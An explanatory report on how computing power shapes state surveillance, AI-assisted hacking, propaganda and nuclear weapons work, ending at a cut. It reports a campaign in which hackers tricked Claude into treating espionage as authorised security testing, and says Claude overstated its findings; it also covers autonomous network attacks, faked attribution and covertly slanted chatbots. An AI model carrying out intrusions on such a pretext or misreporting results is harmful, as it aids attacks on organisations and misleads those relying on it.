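AI models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A minute of English conversation is about 200 tokens, so a million three-minute calls an hour produce 1,000,000 × 24 × 3 × 200 = 14.4 billion tokens a day. People would need 1.2 million hours to listen to one day's calls, which is a full eight-hour shift for 150,000 people.

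The table shows what the work would cost with two of OpenAI's models, at the rates the company listed in August 2025. The costs are based on the model reading each call once and writing a 50-token note on it.

| Daily cost | GPT-5 nano (small) | GPT-5 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 14.4 billion tokens | $720 | $18,000 |
| Writing 1.2 billion tokens of notes | $480 | $12,000 |
| Total per day | $1,200 | $30,000 |
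| Total per year | About $440,000 | About $11 million |

AI prices have fallen steeply since then, so the same quality of reading would cost less in December 2026. But the table excludes transcription, which could cost more than the reading. OpenAI charged about 0.3 cents a minute for its cheaper transcription model in 2025, which comes to $216,000 a day. An agency with its own chips would pay far less. The table also excludes the instructions the model needs with every call, the databases, the staff who check the results, and the cost of obtaining the calls. Many languages also need more tokens than English.

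The number of chips matters more than the price, because a spy agency may not want to send its intercepts to a commercial service. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so one that uses 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, it can process about 4,000 tokens a second. The calls arrive at 167,000 tokens a second, so about 42 chips could process them all, with some more needed to write the notes. The Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of well over a million H100s.

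Unit 8200's target was a million calls an hour from the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. If people in China talked on the phone as much, reading all their calls once would take about 11,000 chips. Large computers start to matter when a state wants more than a quick reading. Rereading everyone's last month of calls every night would mean 30 times as much reading, which would take about 320,000 chips for China. A state short of chips could avoid most of that rereading by keeping summaries and going back only to the calls of people who looked suspicious.

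### The NSA, from Snowden's files to 2026

XKeyscore was the search system in Edward Snowden's files that attracted the most attention. According to a 2008 training presentation, which the Guardian published in July 2013, it ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. An analyst's query went to every site, and each searched its own store and sent back the matches. Analysts could search for an email address or for unusual behavior, such as a person writing German in Pakistan. Most sites could keep the contents of messages for only three to five days and the records of who contacted whom for about 30 days. The busiest took in more than 20 terabytes a day and had to delete some of it after 24 hours.

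Britain's GCHQ had a similar system, Tempora, which stored traffic from undersea cables for three days. By 2012 about 300 British and 250 American analysts were working through it, according to the Guardian. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that another NSA system could record every phone call in a foreign country and keep the recordings for 30 days. Analysts listened to less than one percent of the recordings. Documents that The Intercept published in 2015 describe NSA software that turned speech into rough text, so analysts could search for words in recordings that nobody had heard.

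The NSA built a much larger store in Bluffdale, Utah. Most public knowledge of its size comes from budgets and building plans, not from Snowden's leaks. It cost around $1.5 billion, has about 100,000 square feet of computer halls and can draw 65 megawatts of power. Forbes reported in 2013 that engineers who studied the plans guessed it could hold between 3 and 12 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Even 3 exabytes would hold more than 200 years of recordings at a million calls an hour. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that electrical surges had destroyed equipment and delayed the building's opening by a year.

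The agency could therefore store far more than it could understand, and it now hopes AI will help it make sense of more of that data. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also announced a reorganisation that month, due to begin in October, into five mission centres, including one for AI.

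These are plans, and outsiders know little about what the NSA's AI already does. A records request from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) quotes officials as saying the agency has used AI "for a very long time". The group's lawsuit a few weeks later (ACLU, 2024) adds that these uses include identifying speakers by their voices. It also cites a joint review in which the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department found basic gaps in how the agency keeps track of its AI, so even the NSA's leaders may not have had a full list.

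### Xinjiang

The Chinese region of Xinjiang is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Since 2017 the authorities there have detained a million or more of them, by most outside estimates, and have used computers to help choose whom to detain.

Paul Mozur and Don Clark of the New York Times reported in 2020 that the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, in the capital of Xinjiang, used Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse police video. Its machines could process more footage in a day than a person could watch in a year. A year of non-stop viewing is 8,760 hours, which 365 cameras record in one day, so the comparison shows only that the centre could handle more than 365 cameras. Its actual capacity may have been much higher.

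The police platform that produced the lists seems to have needed even less computing. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a copy of its mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app directed officers to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their front door or had apps such as WhatsApp on their phones. These are simple rules, and officials typed in much of the information after visiting people's homes.

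In one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They could do this because they had the staff. Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 police and security jobs in about a year from August 2016, according to a count by the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold.

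### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

The clearest case of a spy agency turning to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, comes from Israel. In August 2025, *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025) in The Guardian and *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* in +972 Magazine reported the results of a joint investigation. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

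Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record everyone, because some of the 2015 knife attackers were teenagers unknown to any security service. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then helped the unit build a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit began storing the calls of millions of people. Its target was a million calls an hour, which may have meant only the busiest hours, since that rate all day would come to more than four calls for every Palestinian.

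By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data from across its forces on Microsoft's Dutch servers. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* puts the calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. One copy would fit on four hundred 20-terabyte disks, which is not much equipment for such a huge number of conversations. The reporters' sources said the military's own servers had no room for the calls, but one said that buying servers and processors would have been much cheaper than moving to Azure. Another thought Sariel had won his budget with buzzwords. Israel probably didn't need Microsoft to store the calls, but using Azure gave it the space faster and left more room to grow. The unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much within a few years.

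Azure also gave the military ready-made AI. The Associated Press found that the army used it to transcribe and translate calls and texts, which it then checked against its own targeting systems, according to SecurityWeek. The unit also had its own tools, including "noisy message", which gave each Palestinian's text messages a danger rating. Pan-African News Wire (2025) also mentions a ChatGPT-like system for analysing surveillance data.

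Three intelligence sources told +972 that officers had used the stored calls to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several said that the surveillance had saved Israeli lives by catching people who talked about becoming martyrs, though they gave no case that an outsider could check. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it looked through that person's calls for an excuse, and that by then "almost no one" was clean.

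Microsoft first said it had known nothing about any surveillance of civilians. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Dutch storage and the use of AI services. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off the storage and AI services involved because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military had told +972 that Microsoft was not storing or processing any of the military's data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own business records.

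Microsoft did not open the files because it promises customers not to, so it has not confirmed that they contained phone calls. In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts. The Decoder criticised the account for not mentioning that staff had left Microsoft's Israeli branch.

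Microsoft's withdrawal, which Lawfare compares to a "kill switch" in private hands, was a real but weak restraint. Within days of the August articles, and weeks before Microsoft acted, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the calls out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting such services. A state that rents computing power abroad depends on foreign companies and courts, but it can look for another supplier or buy its own disks.

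### Did the surveillance work?

The best evidence on bulk collection in the United States comes from a programme that barely needed AI. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the information was "not essential to preventing attacks", and that investigators could readily have got it with ordinary court orders. A month later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to secret files, reviewed the government's examples. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He wasn't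 planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to a suspect. The NSA had already shut this version down by the time the board reported in 2020 that it had cost $100 million over four years and had given the FBI new information only twice.

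Other kinds of collection did better. In 2014 the same board judged that intercepting chosen foreigners' messages through American companies had helped to uncover plots. In Britain, David Anderson, a senior lawyer with security clearance, studied about 60 cases supplied by the intelligence agencies for his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) and concluded that bulk interception had a proven use. The agencies presumably picked good cases, but he also had access to staff and secret documents. XKeyscore's managers claimed in training slides that it had helped to capture more than 300 terrorists by 2008, but outsiders have not been able to check that number.

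Israel's surveillance failed badly on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, one of the most closely watched places in the world. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier, but senior officers thought Hamas was incapable of carrying it out. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed her concerns. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which it considered a waste of effort. Yuval Abraham, one of the reporters who investigated the unit, said in an interview quoted by Pan-African News Wire that the army had spent years "fetishizing artificial intelligence and big data". More computing power might have helped to connect the warnings, but it would not have convinced the colonel that they were right.

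#### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Surveillance may be better at discouraging protest than at finding a few attackers. The strongest evidence for this is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines news reports of protests, demands and threats across China with government records of the facial recognition software that local police had bought.

Police buy more facial recognition software after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it reduces unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but not what the police bought the year before. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) would have, based on 18 weather measurements, such as rain and thunder, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then tested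 whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police already owned more of the software.

One standard deviation more software, roughly the typical gap between a prefecture and the average, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, it cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, which suggests that the software mattered because people could not watch all the video. AI bought by other parts of the local government made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities.

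The size of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error in the main estimate runs from almost nothing to about half, and an earlier draft, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022), put the effect of the software alone at half instead of a quarter. The measure of unrest also comes from news reports, so places that hide protests well might look like places that prevent them. The economists reply that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably not treat alike. They also warn against crediting AI with most of China's political stability.

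None of this required a giant computer. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. Facial recognition software typically turns each face into a few hundred numbers, say 512, and compares them with the numbers for every stored face. Comparing one face with 30 million others takes about 30 billion multiplications and additions, and a modern AI chip could in principle run that search thousands of times a second. Accuracy is harder to achieve. Segal, the NSA researcher, warned in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* that such software behaves unpredictably with kinds of faces missing from its training data.

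### Do access, law and police matter more?

Many critics would say computing power is the wrong thing to worry about. Israel could record Palestinians' calls because it controls the territory and much of the telephone infrastructure. The NSA obtained Americans' phone records through secret court orders, and had to end the bulk programme when Congress changed the law. Xinjiang's simple rules led to mass detention because the region had tens of thousands of new police and no independent courts to stop them.

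The objection is right that a government does not need a supercomputer for mass surveillance. If a few hundred chips are enough to transcribe and analyse the calls of several million people, almost any state can afford them, and denying a state a supercomputer would not protect its citizens. An open-weight model would be good enough for most of the analysis. The largest data centres would help mainly with constantly reanalysing the transcripts, or with processing video from an entire country.

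AI still matters, because governments already hold, or can buy, a great deal of data that they have never had the staff to examine. A legal right to collect everything becomes far more dangerous when AI can analyse all of it. One point in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was whether American agencies may use AI to analyse such data about their own citizens.

AI may also change how many police a government needs. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In Xinjiang, however, police hiring soared alongside the new technology, probably because software can replace people who watch and listen, but a government still needs officers to search homes and fill camps.

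Citizens can keep data from the state by using encrypted apps or talking in person. This works only where the state tolerates it. In Xinjiang, the police treated having such an app as a reason to investigate.

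## What does computing power add to hacking and other covert operations?

An encrypted app protects a message only while it travels between phones. A spy who breaks into either phone can read it there, so intelligence agencies put great effort into hacking. For most of the internet's history, this work needed skilled people far more than large computers. AI agents now do part of it. These are models that can use software tools and choose each next step based on the results, and a state can run more of them by paying for more chips.

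### Why hackers were scarce

Files leaked by Edward Snowden show how much a shortage of staff limited the NSA's hacking. The Washington Post reported from them in 2013 that the agency had spying software running on 68,975 machines around the world in 2011, but the project's 1,870 staff could fully use only 8,448 of them, about one in eight. American intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011.

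A hacker has to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and move through the network to something worth stealing without being noticed. One operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. A government with enough chips can start a second copy of an AI agent in minutes, but it cannot double its number of human experts in a year, because training them takes too long and private companies pay them better.

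### How much success does more computing buy?

The best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The institute's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote. The larger budgets substantially raised the success rates of both older and newer models, but the newer ones used the extra tokens better. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

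Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Going from 30 to 60 percent at the same rate would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Returns therefore diminish quickly, but the cost is small. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so one with 2.4 billion tokens might cost around $500.

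Starting again is often a better use of the money. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7^5), for a tenth of the tokens. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may lack a skill the task requires, and a failed attempt may alert the target. The institute found that as the budget per attempt grows, the average cost of a success first falls and then rises, because extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

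#### Simulated company networks

Those tasks mostly tested single skills. The institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, which has no defenders and contains weaknesses planted by the designers.

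In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version with up to 100 million tokens per run, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the results would probably have kept improving beyond that limit.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, better represents a well-run company. Its designers considered the likely threats, had the design reviewed for security, and did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which the table shows alongside earlier ones.

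| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

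GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. No security team was watching, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so the public version would be harder to misuse. Even so, the model found its own way into a carefully designed network, which Mythos did not have to do in April.

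Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses, some in widely used software and mobile systems. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

Success had not clearly levelled off at the budgets the institute tried, though each further gain took a larger increase in budget than the last. Better models probably matter more than bigger budgets. On Zero Energy, switching models raised the result from no successes to a perfect score. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

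### Would a giant data centre help?

Attacking one network takes very little computing. As estimated earlier, one H100 can run a model that uses 100 billion parameters at 4,000 tokens a second, so a run of 100 million tokens would take about seven hours. Almost any government and most criminals could afford that.

The largest data centres would let a state attack a huge number of networks at once. Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, could in theory make about five million hacking attempts a day. The true number could be a hundred times lower, or about 50,000, because models write more slowly than they read and frontier models may be larger than this estimate assumes. An agency attacking at even the lower rate would soon run short of worthwhile targets, and it would probably get caught. Computing power removes one limit on hacking, but officials still have to decide which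 networks are worth risking a diplomatic crisis over.

Having the best model gives a state a clearer advantage, though perhaps a short one. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models tested 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

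A lead of a few months can still make a big difference in hacking ability. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first did so. On another test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

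### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts.

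The hackers chose the targets and tricked Claude into treating the work as authorised security testing. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by Anthropic's estimate, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

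Several security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had not named the victims or published the technical traces that other companies would normally use to look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not check how new the attack was. Some asked why the hackers had got such good results from a model that often refused or frustrated ordinary users. Anthropic also had to correct its report, which had at first described thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said there were thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because, if it counts actions, a large share of them may have been routine steps that older software could already automate.

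Anthropic had mixed motives in telling the story, which advertised Claude's abilities but also revealed that a foreign state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it, though it is less certain how much people contributed.

Anthropic could see the attack only because Claude ran on computers it monitored. When a state runs an open-weight model on its own chips, no AI company can monitor what it does. For covert work, this secrecy may be the main benefit of owning computing power, and it requires only a few servers.

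Investigators may also find it harder to tell who is responsible. They often identify hacking groups by habits such as which tools a group prefers and the order in which it uses them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents imitated the documented methods of known groups. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced hacking group, often one working for a state.) If such imitation becomes good enough, a state could make its own hacking look like another country's.

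### What happened in 2026

In one of the best-documented cases of the new year, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks, according to a February report by Amazon's security staff. The attackers relied on weak passwords and on control pages that owners had left open to the internet, and they discovered no new flaws. When a target was well protected, they usually gave up and tried another.

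On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement published on the NSA's website (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They advised leaders to get the basics right and act quickly, and said that having the most tools would not bring success. The agency heads have access to secret information, but their warning is a forecast, not evidence that the change had already happened.

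At first, attacks did not rise as much as the warning suggested. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but nobody had seen a comparable increase in attacks by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as already exposed passwords.

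By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had changed its assessment. It reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used agent software designed for testing a client's own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks to the combination of these programs, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

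These cases support the claim that AI makes hacking cheaper, but not that it limits hacking to fewer groups, because the attackers the NCSC describes didn't need their own frontier model or a large computer. The strongest states may be doing much more in secret, and their best operations would be the least likely to appear in such reports.

### Mythos and the NSA

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held back a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave access to a small group of testers, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) names the NSA as one of them. Axios had reported in April, citing anonymous sources, that the agency was using the model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

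Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Mythos had got into nearly all the classified systems on which the government tried it. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed a narrower claim, that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a red-team test. In such a test, people attack their own side's systems to find the weak points, so no outsider had broken in.

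The official's statement does not confirm Warner's "nearly all", because finding flaws in a system is different from getting into it. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, which gives him good access to what the agency learned, but he did not run the test. The test's significance also depends on how many systems it included and where Mythos started. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a model that starts inside one has a much easier task than an outside attacker, who would first have to reach it.

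The test shows that the NSA had early access to a model that most other governments lacked, and that it used the model on American systems. How far the agency has used Mythos against foreign networks is secret. Any lead it gained may have been brief. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests. The gap was wider in the British tests, where GPT-5.5 succeeded three times on The Last Ones and Mythos six times, but the two competing companies were still fairly close.

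### Finding flaws and repairing them

Software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside its Mythos model to help companies and open-source programmers secure important software. It committed more than $100 million, mostly in free use of the model. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners.

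More computing power helps find software flaws by allowing more attempts. In an early example, Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a bug that had been there for 27 years, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The search also found several dozen other problems. A defender with a large budget can therefore search a program thoroughly before most attackers start.

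Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it, and then every user has to install it. When Anthropic announced the project, developers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had found. Until the flaws are repaired, a list of them can be used for hacking, and a government that obtained the list by law or theft would get the results of the whole search without running it.

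For more than five years, the NSA secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw a month later. In May, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Computing power would not have protected owners who had not installed Microsoft's repair.

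AI has sped up the repair of software flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But attackers can learn from each published repair where the old flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it before slower users update. A partial repair may also leave an opening. In experiments for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress another model had already made in a system, which saved it time and money.

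Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now because they can use it more freely. An intruder may not care if an agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital cannot let an agent change its systems without checking. Many defensive problems are about budgets, permission and responsibility, which a faster model doesn't solve.

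Dividing a network into separate zones is an old defence that still works well against AI attackers. *Synthetic APTs* found that an unopposed AI attacker took about 4 hours to compromise a simple network and about 48 hours to compromise a divided one. When AI defenders were present, the attackers won every contest on the simple network and lost every contest on the divided one. Newer models may do better, as Zero Energy suggests, but a two-day delay gives a security team a chance to act.

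AI may therefore widen the gap between organisations that repair their systems quickly and those that don't. Big software companies and well-funded governments could become safer, while small firms, local councils and poor countries would remain easy targets for any state that wanted to attack them.

### Covert influence campaigns

Fake accounts and websites need even less computing than hacking. At the 2025 price of OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model, writing a million posts of 50 tokens each would cost about $20.

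AI-written text can persuade people. In an experiment on about 8,000 Americans, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that 24 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim. Agreement rose to 47 percent among those who read real foreign propaganda and 44 percent among those who read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Getting people to read propaganda is much harder than producing it. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert campaigns using its models, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the company Graphika studied fake accounts that had promoted pro-Western views for years, and found that most of their posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares. Meta later linked the accounts to people in the US military.

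Even a campaign with a large audience may change few minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The researchers found no measurable effect on attitudes or votes. The study covered only one platform and could have missed a small effect that mattered in a close election.

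A company whose chatbot people already use would not have to compete for their attention in this way. If the company or a government secretly slanted the chatbot's answers, those answers could reach far more people than a network of fake accounts could, and each user would see only their own conversation.

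## What does computing power add to weapons and warfare?

Hacking and propaganda need little computing power, but weapon designers have wanted the largest computers available since 1945, and nuclear simulations still run on some of the world's biggest machines. Armies now also use AI to find and choose targets. Some of the most important computers on the battlefield fit inside a small drone.

### From ENIAC to the hydrogen bomb

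The US Army's ENIAC computer ran its first job on 10 December 1945, a still-classified problem from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory rather than artillery tables, according to APS's *December 1945*. The problem probably concerned the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but he didn't know whether the deuterium would get hot enough to burn before the heat escaped.

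ENIAC's calculation for Edward Teller's hydrogen bomb didn't show whether the design would work, according to the historian Anne Fitzpatrick's *Teller's Technical Nemeses*. The machine had only about 1,000 bits of memory, so the scientists treated the bomb as if it had one dimension and left out several effects. Even this simplified calculation used 95 percent of the machine's control capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the job would take 100 people four years by hand. In 1950 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam tried a simplified version with slide rules, and the results suggested that Teller's design wouldn't work. Another run on ENIAC then convinced most of the people who saw it that the design was flawed.

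In January 1951 Ulam thought of a different design for the hydrogen bomb, and Teller improved it. The new design was easier to calculate, and the United States tested it successfully in November 1952. Nobody completed the full calculation for Teller's first design until the late 1960s.

Fitzpatrick argues that a shortage of computing power was an important reason the hydrogen bomb took so long. That seems right, but with a better computer, researchers would mainly have learned sooner that Teller's first idea would not work, and they would still have needed Ulam's.

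### Simulation instead of test explosions

The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices by the time it stopped in 1992 and turned to simulation.

A simulation divides the warhead into small cells. The computer stores the temperature, pressure and other properties of each cell, calculates how they will change over a tiny fraction of a second, and repeats the process. Halving the width of the cells shows finer detail, but a three-dimensional simulation then needs eight times as many. The time steps usually have to be halved too, which makes the total work 16 times as large.

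El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that cost about $600 million, now does this work. Scientists from all three American weapons laboratories use it to study how old or replaced parts would affect a warhead, and to work on new designs such as the W87-1, a warhead for the next intercontinental missile. The government plans to deploy the W87-1 without a test explosion. El Capitan is about 19 times as fast as Sierra, the laboratory's previous machine. By the 16-fold rule, that is enough speed to make the cells about half as wide, or to run the old simulation many more times with slightly different assumptions.

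The laboratories also need to check their simulations against records of past explosions and against experiments that stop short of a nuclear blast. In 2006, for example, government scientists relied heavily on measurements of ageing plutonium when they concluded that the plutonium cores of American warheads would last at least 85 years.

Nuclear weapons themselves need far less computing than this. The speeds in the table are rough and not strictly comparable, because the machines did different kinds of arithmetic.

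| Computer | Operations per second | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1945 | 5,000 | Simplified test of Teller's first design |
| MANIAC, 1952 | 10,000 | Calculations for the first working hydrogen bomb |
| J501, 1965 | 50,000 | Design of China's first hydrogen bomb |
| CDC 6600, late 1960s | 3 million | Full calculation of Teller's abandoned design |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1 trillion | First of the American machines bought to replace testing |
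| A good phone, 2026 | 2 trillion | For comparison |
| El Capitan | 1.8 billion billion | Ageing and new warheads |

Every country that built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and 1960s used less computing power than a modern phone has. More power has since helped governments to maintain and refine their weapons, but a country without a supercomputer could still build a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium or enriched uranium. A new nuclear state would gain less from a supercomputer than an established one, because it would have no records of its own explosions to check simulations against. The United States has carried out about a thousand tests and China about 45. The American records may be a bigger advantage than the American computers, since a rival can buy or build more chips but cannot openly test that many bombs.

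Even some American officials have doubted that having the fastest supercomputer is worth much. In 2010, President Obama's science advisers warned that an arms race over raw speed could take money from more original research, according to Popular Science's *The Global Race To Build The Fastest Supercomputer*. Tim Stevens of King's College London asked, "who says you have to be the fastest?"

#### Hypersonic missiles

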